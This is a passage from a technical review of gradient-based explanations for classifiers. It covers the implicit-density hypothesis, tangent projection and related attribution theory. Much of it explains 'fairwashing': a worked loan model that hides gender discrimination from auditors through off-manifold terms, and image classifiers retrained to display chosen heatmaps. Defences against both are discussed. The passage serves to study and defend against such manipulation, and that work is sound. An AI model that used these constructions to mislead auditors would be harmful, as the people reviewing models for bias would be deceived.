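None of the generated images looks realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-norm-regularised networks are smoother and less noisy than the others. The logit gradients of these two networks also resemble the objects most, while those of the anti-score-matched network are the noisiest.

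The GAN-test scores depend heavily on the settings. Srinivas and Fleuret tried 20 combinations of weights for score matching and the stabilising penalty. The best combination had a GAN-test score of 85.64 per cent, higher than that of gradient-norm regularisation, and an accuracy of 75.37 per cent. Seven of the 20 scored below the baseline's 59.47 per cent, including one that scored 40.72 per cent but still had a test accuracy of 71.37 per cent. The GAN-test is also only a rough measure of how well a network models density, since a network can pass it with one recognisable peak per class and still assign the wrong density to most real images.

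A second comparison measured how the density changes when noise is added to a real image. The ratio of the two densities is exp(f_i(x + noise) − f_i(x)), because the unknown constant cancels. Score matching and gradient-norm regularisation made the density less sensitive to noise, and anti-score-matching made it more sensitive. Score matching penalises almost the same difference during training, so its result mainly confirms that the training worked.

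The baseline, an ordinary network, assigned noisy images a higher density than real ones, while a good model of photographs would do the opposite. This counts against the suggestion that ordinary training brings the implicit density close to the real one.

### Deleting the least important pixels

If a deletion test, also called a pixel-perturbation test, measures the change in a logit, it measures the log of the density ratio between the altered image and the original. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that such a test measures the sensitivity of the implicit density model, not the classifier. In their own tests, they replaced the pixels that a saliency map ranked lowest with the image's mean pixel value and counted how many images the network still classified correctly.

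When pixels were deleted using each network's own gradients, the networks trained with score matching and gradient-norm regularisation kept the most accuracy, and the one trained with anti-score-matching kept the least. But a network that tolerates noise may also tolerate missing pixels, regardless of which ones are deleted. To remove this advantage, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of each of the four networks to select pixels for deletion, but measured only the baseline network's accuracy. The gradients from score matching and gradient-norm regularisation again did best, identifying the baseline's unimportant pixels better than the baseline's own gradients did. Tests on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, gave the same ranking.

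It is odd for another network's gradients to explain a classifier better than its own do. One possible reason is that the smoother gradients show where the object is. Replacing the background with a uniform colour would probably do little harm to any competent classifier, so a map of the object would score well even if it contained no information specific to the baseline. The score would then depend more on information about the images than on information about the network.

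### Density or smoothness

Gradient-norm regularisation is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis because it is not designed to fit a density. In the bell-curve example, dropping the second-derivative term leaves a²/2, which is smallest at a = 0, where the density is completely flat. Srinivas and Fleuret were surprised by the method's GAN-test score and left the explanation to future work.

Smoothness could account for most of the results. Score matching and gradient-norm regularisation both penalise steep gradients, while anti-score-matching rewards curvature and so makes the logits rougher. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) links the scattered look of raw gradients to the network's architecture and the sharpness of the function it computes, without reference to density. Comparing Srinivas and Fleuret's four networks does not show whether density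 or smoothness is responsible, because the changes meant to improve the density also made the logits smoother.

However, a network that does better on one of these properties can do worse on the other. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the energies of CIFAR-10 images with those of adversarial versions, which differ by small changes chosen to mislead the classifier. The mean gap was 10.18 for a standard network, 5.93 for a JEM and 1.46 for a network trained on adversarial images, so energies around real images were most stable in the adversarially trained network. Yet the energies of real and generated images overlapped more in JEMs than in adversarially trained networks.

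Srinivas and Fleuret's penalties changed the predictions as well as the implicit density, as the differences in accuracy show. A cleaner experiment would change only the density. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so one could freeze a trained classifier, fit only g by score matching and see how the maps change. Any improvement would then come from the density, not from better or smoother predictions.

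Srinivas and Fleuret do not know why ordinary training would fit a density. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent may contain a hidden penalty on gradient size. Weight decay offers another explanation. When it has made the mean logit constant, a logit gradient can have structure just because the predictions depend on the object in the image. The implied density of such a network is lowest where all classes are equally likely, so it partly reflects the classifier's confidence.

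Even correct predictions do not guarantee accurate gradients. *DiffRatio* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when a classifier is trained to tell two distributions apart, its estimate of the log-density ratio can converge to the true value at every input while the gradients of that estimate fail to converge. Ruling this out requires an extra assumption about how regular the estimated gradients are.

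### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two papers from 2025 found little sign of the data's structure in the gradients of ordinary classifiers. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* studies attempts to reconstruct typical training images from a trained classifier. Throughout the reconstruction, the loss gradients of networks with standard training stayed poorly aligned with the tangent directions of the data manifold. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* reports that the gradients of a classifier without robust training changed too abruptly between successive steps of image generation to guide the process usefully. The first result concerns loss gradients, which do not depend on p(x), so it applies to the fixed part of the logit gradient and does not test the density hypothesis.

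In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test. They trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture on ImageNet, varying the weight on density modelling from 0 (pure classification) to 1 (pure density modelling). They compared each network's attribution maps with the regions people had marked as useful for recognising the object. Agreement was highest at a weight of 0.3 and lower at both ends. The maps were diffuse and fragmented without density modelling, and lost their focus on the object with too much of it.

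This supports the claim that some density modelling improves the maps, but not that more is always better. The decline at high weights may simply be because these networks were trained less on classification, and the one at weight 1 was not trained on it at all. The maps also differ from plain logit gradients, because the networks worked on compressed images and Chang Ortega and colleagues used the decompression network to carry the attributions back to pixels. A map can agree with people without showing what the network relied on.

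Ordinary networks also seem to retain information about what their training images look like. In *Discriminative Score Function*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated images from unmodified classifiers, object detectors and image encoders, starting from noise and using no labels. They adjusted each image until the weight change that training on it would produce lined up with the network's existing weights. The resulting images have coherent visual structure. But the method relies on gradients with respect to the weights, and structure in those gradients need not appear in the input gradient of a logit.

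### What a well-fitted density would show

Even a perfect fit would not turn logit gradients into explanations of a classification. Suppose x₁ follows a bell curve centred on 1 in class A and on −1 in class B, while x₂ follows a bell curve centred on 0 in both, all with variance 1. The logits of a perfect density model are, up to a shared constant,

f_A = −½(x₁ − 1)² − ½x₂² and f_B = −½(x₁ + 1)² − ½x₂²

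The difference f_A − f_B is 2x₁, so its gradient is (2, 0) and x₂ has no effect on the class probabilities. But at the input (1, 3), the gradient of f_A alone is (0, −3). Its x₁ component is zero, although only x₁ distinguishes the classes, and its x₂ component is large because 3 is an unusual value for x₂.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) revised the original hypothesis in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, such as a background that is equally likely for every class. The best possible classifier does not need to model the distractor, and they prove that the gradients of its class probabilities follow only the signal. They therefore argue that interpretable gradients depend on the distribution of the signal rather than the distribution of whole images. They also attribute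 interpretable gradients mainly to robustness against changes that move an image off the data manifold, based partly on a comparison of robust networks' gradients with the scores of diffusion models.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid using logit gradients for interpretation. If practitioners can't avoid them, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend using only networks trained with score matching or gradient-norm regularisation, because their gradients are better estimates of the gradient of the data distribution. These gradients are useful to someone who wants to know what would make an image more typical of its class. But someone who wants to interpret a classifier already in use would have to train a replacement, and the new gradients would describe the replacement, not the original.

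## A loan model with a redundant feature

A classifier with a single output has no common logit shift, but its gradient can be changed in another way because real inputs occupy only part of the input space. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model discriminates against women while its gradients highlight the applicant's finances. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) follows earlier work by the same team that introduced the word "fairwashing" and LaundryML, an algorithm that rationalises a black-box model's decisions. Anders and colleagues instead alter the model and leave the explanation method unchanged.

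### Two models with the same decisions

The bank uses logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, called the logit, and applies the sigmoid to get a probability. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so every man's logit lies between 0.9 and 1.0 and every woman's between −0.9 and −0.8. If the bank lends whenever the probability exceeds one half, it lends to every man and to no woman. The gradient of the logit is the list of weights, (0.9, 0.1), which makes the discrimination obvious.

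The bank now adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid. Everyone pays a flat rate, so tax always equals 0.4 times income. The original model ignores the new input and has the gradient (0.9, 0.1, 0). The modified model has the logit

0.9 gender + 0.1 income + 1000 (0.4 income − tax) = 0.9 gender + 400.1 income − 1000 tax

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so the two models give everyone the same probability. But the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Anders and colleagues rescale each explanation so that its absolute values add to one. On that scale, gender's share of the explanation falls from 90 per cent to 0.06 per cent.

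Multiplying each weight by the value of its input shows how the models arrive at the same result. For a woman with an income of 0.5, who pays 0.2 in tax, the contributions are:

| | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 0.05 | 200.05 |
| Tax | 0 | −200 |
| Logit | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Probability of a loan | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the modified model, the income and tax contributions almost cancel, leaving the same 0.05 that income contributes in the original. The slopes cancel in the same way. An applicant who earns 0.1 more also pays 0.04 more tax, which changes the modified logit by 40.01 − 40 = 0.01, as in the original. An auditor who added the two financial contributions would therefore get the right answer from either model, but a chart of the modified model that shows the size of each contribution separately makes gender look negligible.

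Differentiating the probability, which removes the effect of a common logit shift, does not help. It multiplies the whole gradient by p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for this applicant, and gives about (0.19, 84, −210). Averaging over noisy copies of the input does not help either, because the modified gradient is the same everywhere. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) confirms this with the same construction in a forecasting model. The second of two readings is always a fixed multiple of the first, and the original forecast uses only the second. The modification raised the first reading's score from 0 to 0.25 under both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and from 0 to 0.20 under KernelSHAP, which replaces input values and measures the change in the output.

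The modification makes the gender weight look small by comparison but does not reduce it. In a linear model, the tax relation only lets the bank shift weight between income and tax. To move weight off gender, the bank would need an input that duplicates gender, such as the applicant's title. A non-linear model could hide gender without any extra input, because gender is always 1 or −1 for real applicants. Replacing 0.9x, where x is gender, with 0.45(3x − x³) still gives 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, but the slope of the new term is zero at both values. The gradient would then be (0, 0.1, 0) for every applicant.

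### Flat and curved data

If we treat gender as continuous, the tax relation confines the loan data to a plane in three-dimensional space. More generally, if the data lie on a flat d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space, every data point x satisfies D − d linear constraints, n_i·x = b_i, where each n_i is normal to the surface. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reaches the same count by considering how the data are generated. If d hidden variables determine all the features, a data point can move in only d independent directions while remaining realistic.

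Each constraint gives the bank another expression that is always zero on the data. Adding multiples of them all to the logit w·x leaves every output on the data unchanged and turns the gradient into

w + λ₁n₁ + λ₂n₂ + … + λ_{D−d}n_{D−d}

If the normal directions n_i are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, we can give the gradient any normal part by setting each λ_i to the desired component along n_i minus the existing one. This leaves the gradient's tangent part unchanged.

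The same method works on a curved surface. Suppose the data lie on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 and the logit is x₂. The function c = ½(x₁² + x₂² − 1) is zero on the circle, and its gradient there is (x₁, x₂), which points outwards. Adding λc to the logit changes the gradient at (1, 0) from (0, 1) to (λ, 1). The multiplier λ can also vary from point to point. By the product rule, the gradient of λc is λ∇c + c∇λ, and the second term is zero on the circle because c is zero there. The part of the gradient perpendicular to the circle can therefore be large at one data point and zero at another.

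Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this, an extension theorem. Let S be a smooth d-dimensional surface in the D-dimensional input space, and suppose S does not cross itself and contains its limit points. Take any smooth function f on S, and at each point of S choose a vector perpendicular to S, with the vectors varying smoothly from point to point. Then there is a smooth function F on the whole input space that equals f on S and whose gradient at each point of S has the chosen vector as its perpendicular component. The function f already determines the gradient's component tangent to S.

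The proof begins near a single point p of the surface. It uses local coordinates u₁ to u_D in which S is the set where the last D − d coordinates are zero. For the circle, these could be the angle and the distance from the circle. If the last D − d coordinates measure distance at right angles to S, and v_i is the chosen normal component in direction i, a suitable local function is

F_p = f(u₁, …, u_d) + Σ v_i(u₁, …, u_d) u_i

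with the sum running over the normal directions. On S every u_i in the sum is zero, so F_p equals f, and the derivative in direction i is v_i.

One set of coordinates seldom covers a whole surface, so the proof covers S with overlapping patches and blends the local functions. The blending weights, which mathematicians call a partition of unity, are smooth functions ψ_p. Each is non-zero only inside its own patch, and together they add to one on S and just around it. Setting F = Σ ψ_p F_p and applying the product rule gives

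∇F = Σ F_p ∇ψ_p + Σ ψ_p ∇F_p

On S, all the local functions equal f, so the first sum is f times the gradient of Σ ψ_p, which is zero because the weights always add to one. The second sum is a weighted average of vectors that all equal the desired gradient, so the two sums add up to that gradient.

Anders and colleagues could not find the theorem in the literature but suspect it is obvious to differential geometers. Their main statement requires the chosen normal vectors to be the gradients of some function. The version in their appendix drops this condition, which the proof never uses.

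### How closely a chosen explanation can be matched

Images have far more normal directions than tangent ones, so most of the gradient can be chosen freely. For any classifier output g and any target explanation h, Anders and colleagues construct a function that equals g on the data manifold and whose gradient matches h with a mean squared error of at most d/D, where d is the number of tangent directions and D is the number of pixels. For the digits, with ten tangent directions in 1,024 pixels, the bound is about 0.0098.

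The argument uses the extension theorem. In coordinates aligned with the surface, the D − d normal components can match the target exactly, while the d tangent components keep their original values. If the gradient and the target are both scaled so that every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each tangent component differs from its target by at most 1. The squared errors therefore add up to at most d, and their average over all D components is at most d/D. With some extra conditions, the researchers extend the proof to the gradient multiplied by the input and to one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes relevance scores backwards through a network.

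The bound depends on the scaling. If the derivatives and the target can be as large as C, the bound in the original units is 4C²d/D. For the digits, C = 5 raises it from 0.0098 to 0.98. A small mean squared error also doesn't guarantee a visible likeness. If the target is 0.5 at ten pixels and zero at the other 1,014, a blank map has an error of 0.0024, which is well within the bound.

The d/D bound can also fail if the limit of 0.5 holds only for individual pixels or features, which is how users see an explanation. The proof requires that limit for components along and across the surface. On the line where two thermometers always agree, suppose the original gradient is (0.5, 0.5) and the target is (−0.5, −0.5). Both vectors lie entirely along the line, so the gradient can't be moved closer to the target without changing predictions. The mean squared error is 1, but d/D is only ½. In coordinates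 along and across the line, the vectors are about (0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0), which exceed the limit. An image with a gradient of 0.5 at every pixel and a target of −0.5 at every pixel would raise the same problem, since making every pixel brighter is a plausible tangent direction.

The smallest achievable error is the squared length of the tangent part of ∇g − h, divided by D. If viewers see only a rescaled heatmap, the modeller can also do what the bank did and make the normal part so large that the original gradient becomes invisible. How closely the heatmap resembles the target then depends on how much of the target lies along the surface. A target that points in a random direction is easy to match when d is small, because on average only d/D of its squared length comes from its tangent part. A target that resembles a realistic change to the image is harder to match.

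### What training finds

The extension theorem guarantees that a suitable smooth function exists, but not that a neural network can compute it or that training would produce it. The first problem is minor. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) cites Kurt Hornik's theorem that networks with suitable smooth activation functions can approximate both a function and its derivatives as closely as desired, and proves a similar result for first derivatives in networks of rectified linear units. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2026) shows that a network of fixed size is enough if its activation functions are specially designed. With an approximation, the outputs on the data are nearly equal rather than exactly equal.

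Training by gradient descent does not produce the bank's modified model. For one applicant x with the correct answer y, the update to the weights is proportional to (y − p)x. Every applicant's tax is 0.4 times income, so the tax entry of every update is 0.4 times the income entry. The component of the weights along the normal direction (0, 0.4, −1) therefore never changes. If the weights start at zero, the trained tax weight is always 0.4 times the income weight, so training would produce neither (0.9, 0.1, 0) nor (0.9, 400.1, −1000). If the weights start at small random values, the normal component keeps its small random starting value. The modified model's normal component has a length of about 1,077, so someone would have to put it there on purpose. This argument does not apply to Adam, whose updates do not preserve the 0.4 ratio.

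Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, carry this argument over to neural networks. They study a network with one hidden layer of m rectified linear units, trained by gradient descent on data in a flat subspace. Only the weights of the first layer change during training. As in logistic regression, each update is a combination of data points, so the parts of the weights at right angles to the data keep their random initial values. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the normal part of the input gradient has a length of at least

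√(kℓ / 2mD)

where k is the number of hidden units active on the input and ℓ is the number of normal directions. With half of the units active, and ten-dimensional data in a space of 1,024 dimensions, this is about 0.5. Under additional assumptions, a small step in a normal direction is enough to flip the predicted class.

Ordinary training therefore leaves noise in the normal part of the gradient, so the gradient contains components that the data did not determine even if no one tampers with the model. Melamed and colleagues show that starting from smaller weights, or penalizing the size of the weights, makes these components smaller. To make the gradient show a particular picture, however, the modeller has to train for it, as Anders and colleagues did with image classifiers.

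### Data that fill a region

Two models can agree on all the data and have different gradients only because the data don't vary in every direction. Suppose the tax authority allowed deductions, so that applicants with the same income paid different amounts. Income and tax would then vary independently within some range, and the difference between the two logits, 1000(0.4 income − tax), would no longer be zero for everyone. In general, two differentiable functions that are equal throughout an open region (one that contains a small ball around each of its points) also have equal gradients there. Changing a network's weights without changing its function therefore leaves its input gradients the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes this in its study of how different ways of writing the same function change the gradients with respect to the weights.

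Even small departures from the tax relation make the bank's trick risky. Suppose a man has an income of 0.5 and a recorded tax of 0.201 instead of 0.2. The original model gives him a logit of 0.95, but the modified model gives him −0.05, so the bank refuses the loan. With a multiplier of 10 instead of 1000, the same error would change his logit by only 0.01. The gradient would then be (0.9, 4.1, −10), in which gender still accounts for only 6 per cent. The bank can therefore tolerate some noise in the tax records if it accepts a less extreme explanation. Anders and colleagues avoided this problem because they generated artificial applicants and calculated each one's tax from the income. They had originally used two real credit datasets, but the licences did not allow them to publish the results.

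Real images also lie near, but not exactly on, a low-dimensional flat surface. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions captured 90 per cent of the variance in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 153 captured 95 per cent. For CIFAR-10, another image collection, the figures were 98 and 216 out of 3,072 directions. Because the images still vary somewhat in the other directions, the data has some influence on the gradient there. A curved surface might fit more closely, but no one has shown that photographs lie exactly on one.

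Where data fill a region, models with exactly equal outputs have equal gradients, but models with nearly equal outputs may not. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine this case in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, using a data distribution with positive density everywhere. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be, given its prediction. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. If the model is known to be linear, a gradient is informative because the gradient and one prediction determine the whole function. If the model may differ from a linear function by some small amount ε, the gradient is not informative. One can change the slope of any function in this set to match the given gradient in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained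 input, without changing the function's values at a sample of other points. Learning the gradient therefore shrinks the set, but the remaining functions can fit random labels just as well.

Limits on steepness and curvature restore some of the information in gradients. If two functions of one variable differ by at most ε everywhere, and neither has a second derivative larger than K in magnitude, their slopes differ by at most 2√(εK). With ε = 0.001 and K = 1, this bound is about 0.06. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for classes of functions with low gradients and low curvature. They suggest that a company supplying explanations should also disclose how smooth its model is, or vouch for an explanation throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

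### The tangent projection

Since two models that agree along the whole data manifold share the tangent part of their gradients, Anders and colleagues propose showing only that part. They call the result a tangent-space-projected explanation. Computing it for the loan models means removing the component along the normal direction n = (0, 0.4, −1):

∇f − [(∇f·n) / (n·n)] n

Here n·n is 1.16. For the original model, ∇f·n is 0.04, so the formula subtracts about 0.0345 times n from (0.9, 0.1, 0), which gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). For the modified model, ∇f·n is 1,160.04, so the formula subtracts about 1,000.0345 times n from (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The result is again (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so gender ranks first in both explanations.

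The projection depends on the units of the features, because a change of units changes which directions are at right angles. Anders and colleagues scaled income to lie between 0 and 1 and left tax at 0.4 times that value. The original model gives tax no weight in any units, so its plain gradient is always (0.9, 0.1, 0), but its projected gradient varies:

| Recorded value of tax | Projected gradient (gender, income, tax) |
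|---|---|
| 0.4 × income | (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) |
| 1 × income (tax also scaled to run from 0 to 1) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
| 4 × income (tax in units a tenth of the size) | (0.9, 0.006, 0.024) |

Income ranks above tax in the first row and below it in the last. Multiplying by the feature values doesn't solve the problem, although it makes ordinary linear contributions independent of units. For an income of 0.5, the projected contributions of income and tax change from 0.043 and 0.007 in the first row to 0.025 each in the second, while their total stays at 0.05.

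Tangent projection suits features that can change gradually, so the loan example also depends on treating gender as continuous. Real applicants lie on two parallel lines, one for men and one for women, and the only tangent direction at any applicant is (0, 1, 0.4). Projecting the gradient onto this direction gives (0, 0.086, 0.034), which removes gender, the one input that decides every application.

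The analyst usually doesn't know the manifold, so its tangent directions have to be estimated. Anders and colleagues use two methods. The first finds a data point's nearest neighbours in the training set and fits a flat surface through them. For small greyscale images, they chose a surface of 30 dimensions by checking how well it reconstructed the data. This method fails on CIFAR-10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours are pictures of other things rather than slight variations of it. There, they instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and reconstructs it, and took the directions in which the reconstruction changes most as the code varies. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They justify this second method for an autoencoder with no reconstruction error but have no proof for a real one.

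Small errors in the estimated tax rate can change the projected gradient a lot when the normal part of the gradient is large. If an auditor estimates the rate as 0.401 instead of 0.4, the original model's projected gradient hardly changes, but the modified model's becomes (0.9, −0.78, −0.31). Income now looks almost as important as gender and appears to count against the applicant. The larger the bank makes its multiplier, the more precisely the auditor needs to know the rate.

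### Credit for an unused feature

The original loan model does not use tax, yet its projected gradient gives tax a weight of 0.034. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same behaviour in Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average effect on the output as features become known one at a time. One version fills in the unknown features with values that are realistic given the known ones. When Chen and colleagues applied this version to a linear model that predicts mortality from four health and income measures, a fifth measure, body mass index, received credit even though the model did not use it. This violates the Dummy axiom, under which a feature that never affects a model's output gets a score of zero.

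They argue that the right choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. In a test with real loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by importance and set them to their average values one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the rankings came from the version that breaks the correlations between features. But the test favours that version because it also changes one feature while holding the others fixed, whereas a real applicant whose income changes also pays a different amount of tax. In a second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the version that respects the correlations found more of the 40.

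When features are exactly redundant, no attribution method can meet every reasonable requirement. Consider a third loan model with the weights (0.9, 0, 0.25). It agrees with the original on every applicant because 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, but it uses tax instead of income. The Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for tax in the original model and for income in the third. If models that agree on the data must also receive the same explanation, both features must score zero in both models. The explanation then omits the 0.1 increase in the logit for each unit of income.

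*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* requires that models which agree on the data receive identical attributions, and that a feature score zero if it adds nothing once the others are known. Neither income nor tax adds anything once the other is known, so both must score zero. One way to avoid this is to score income and tax as a group. For the applicant with an income of 0.5, the group contributes 0.05 in all three models, whatever the units.

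## Image classifiers retrained to display a chosen explanation

The bank in the loan example could write down its altered weights because its model was linear. For a deep image classifier, a modeller must find them by training. Heo, Joo and Moon showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) that this often works, a year before Anders and colleagues published the theory.

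### Heatmaps moved on ImageNet

Heo and colleagues took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further with an added penalty on their heatmaps. They applied the penalty to heatmaps from Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), both computed at a late layer, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid. They did not train against plain gradients at that layer because those maps were too noisy.

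The researchers tried three penalties. The first pushed every heatmap towards a bright border whose thickness was one-seventh of the image's width. The second lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, and the third moved the heatmap's centre of mass away from its original position. The researchers counted a heatmap as altered if its penalty value passed a threshold, which they chose by comparing example heatmaps with their penalty values.

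In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of 10,000 validation images whose heatmap changed enough to count. The second is the retrained network's accuracy on the whole validation set. Before retraining, accuracy was 72.4 per cent for VGG19, 76.1 for ResNet50 and 74.4 for DenseNet121.

| Penalty | Heatmap | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2 / 71.5 | 97.3 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 73.7 |
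| Bright frame | LRP | 87.5 / 71.8 | 83.2 / 73.0 | 26.6 / 72.5 |
| Lower top pixels | Grad-CAM | 96.0 / 72.1 | 99.9 / 74.7 | 98.3 / 73.1 |
| Lower top pixels | LRP | 96.3 / 71.6 | 61.5 / 73.7 | 53.8 / 72.3 |
| Move centre | Grad-CAM | 81.0 / 70.6 | 67.3 / 74.7 | 72.7 / 72.4 |
| Move centre | LRP | 99.9 / 70.4 | 63.3 / 73.4 | 51.9 / 72.8 |

Accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 3.1 percentage points. The share of individual predictions that changed could be larger, because newly correct predictions offset newly wrong ones in the accuracy figure.

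Swapping the explanations for two classes was harder. Heo and colleagues made composite pictures of an African elephant and a fire engine, then retrained each network so that its heatmap for each class looked like the original heatmap for the other. With LRP, the swap succeeded on about 95 per cent of 200 new composites for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121.

Changing one kind of heatmap often left the others unchanged. After the researchers retrained VGG19 and ResNet50 against Grad-CAM, the plain gradient at the same layer passed the threshold on at most 0.3 per cent of images. Training against LRP had more effect on the plain gradient, which passed the threshold on 67 to 88 per cent of images with the frame penalty, depending on the network. A misleading Grad-CAM map is therefore weak evidence that the network's input gradients have changed.

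### Whether the networks still relied on the same pixels

A retrained network might produce a new heatmap because it now makes its decisions differently, in which case the heatmap could be accurate. Heo and colleagues describe an income classifier whose layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores were high for race and sex. Retraining removed both from the explanation with essentially no change in accuracy. The retraining hides a bias only if the classifier still uses race and sex.

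They checked this kind of possibility on DenseNet121, after retraining it to give low values to the pixels that had ranked highest in its Grad-CAM maps. They removed parts of each image in the order given by the original heatmap and recorded how fast the prediction weakened. The curves for the original and retrained networks were almost identical, which suggests that both relied on similar parts of the image. Removing parts in the order given by the new heatmap weakened the prediction less than removing them at random, so the new heatmap was a poor guide even to the network that produced it. They report this check for only one of the retrained networks, and not for the income classifier.

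SmoothGrad was much harder to alter. It averages gradients over noisy copies of each image, so retraining has to change the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of the image, not just at the image itself. Heo and colleagues had to accept a loss of about 10 per cent in VGG19's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) to get a convincing frame in its SmoothGrad maps, compared with about 1 per cent in the other experiments.

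The large effect on predictions probably comes from the solution their training reached, not from a mathematical limit, because a large enough common logit shift could put a frame in the SmoothGrad maps without changing any probability.

### The number 42 in every explanation

Anders and colleagues tried to make every explanation match a picture of the number 42 while keeping the class probabilities the same, a stricter task than moving a heatmap. They trained each new network to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the original network's, plus a multiple of the squared difference between its explanation and the picture. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and a VGG16 for CIFAR-10.

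The 42 appeared on test images as well as training images. Its structural similarity (SSIM) to the target was about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that two pictures are identical. Anders and colleagues summarise the cost as a change of about 0.2 per cent in accuracy and a mean squared difference of about 0.001 in the softmax outputs. Their detailed results for the plain gradient show that the cost varied between datasets:

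| Dataset | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) | Mean squared difference in softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97 | 98.84 | 0.0012 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72 | 94.58 | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47 | 91.77 | 0.0084 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points across all four explanation methods tested. The mean squared difference of 0.0084 is also larger than it looks. If a network moves all its confidence from one of ten classes to another, the mean squared difference for that image is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. An average of 0.0084 would result if about 4 per cent of predictions switched completely and the rest stayed the same. The real changes may have been smaller and spread over more images, but the predictions on CIFAR-10 stayed only roughly the same.

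Anders and colleagues write that a single retrained model displayed the 42 under three methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. But their tables list a separate accuracy for each method. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path of inputs, so its maps would be hard to alter with fine ripples in the function around each test image. Because this method also displayed the 42, retraining seems to have changed the function more broadly.

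The experiment does not prove that the change came entirely from directions in which the data never vary. The outputs matched only approximately, so small changes along the data manifold could also have contributed. The training objective does discourage another possible source, which is adding the same amount to every logit. To produce a 42-shaped gradient, that amount would have to vary from image to image, and by the paper's definition the objective compares the logits themselves. The cross-entropy objective that Heo and colleagues used does not penalize such a shift.

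### Subtracting the average of the other logits

*DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) repeated the frame experiment with a defence against shifts common to all logits. Its main method differentiates a class's logit minus the average of the other logits, instead of the class's logit alone. This gives C/(C − 1) times the gradient of the mean-centred logit, where C is the number of classes, so a common shift cancels.

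They retrained four ImageNet networks for one pass through the data to make Grad-CAM highlight the edges of every image. The bright region covered 28 of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 heatmap. They chose this size so that the false heatmap would be about as spread out as a typical heatmap from a network trained with human guidance about where to look. They then measured the mean squared difference between each heatmap before and after retraining:

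| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM with the other logits' average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 |

On the first three networks, subtracting the average removed more than half of the measured change, so retraining seems to have used a common shift. Before retraining, the two versions of Grad-CAM differed by less than 0.001 on all four networks, so common shifts must have contributed little to the original heatmaps, as one would expect if weight decay had kept the mean logit nearly constant.

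A common shift does not fully explain the ConvNeXt result. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by the network's internal activations, and retraining can change either. EigenCAM, which uses only the activations, changed by 0.173 on ConvNeXt and by 0.051 to 0.072 on the other networks, so changes in the activations may explain the exception. Methods that a common shift cannot affect can also be unstable for other reasons. Piland and colleagues tried a version that gives more weight to the strongest competing classes and is equivalent to differentiating the log-odds. On DenseNet-121 it changed by 0.105, slightly more than ordinary Grad-CAM.

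They do not report ImageNet accuracy after retraining, so it is unclear from these results how well the networks preserved their predictions. They do report it for a smaller task with seven classes, distinguishing real irises from printouts, patterned contact lenses and other kinds of iris image. Networks trained to display the frame reached 97.7 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for networks trained to look where human experts had marked important features. The comparison does not include networks trained on the labels alone. Grad-CAM displayed the frame, while the versions that compare logits still highlighted relevant parts of the eye.

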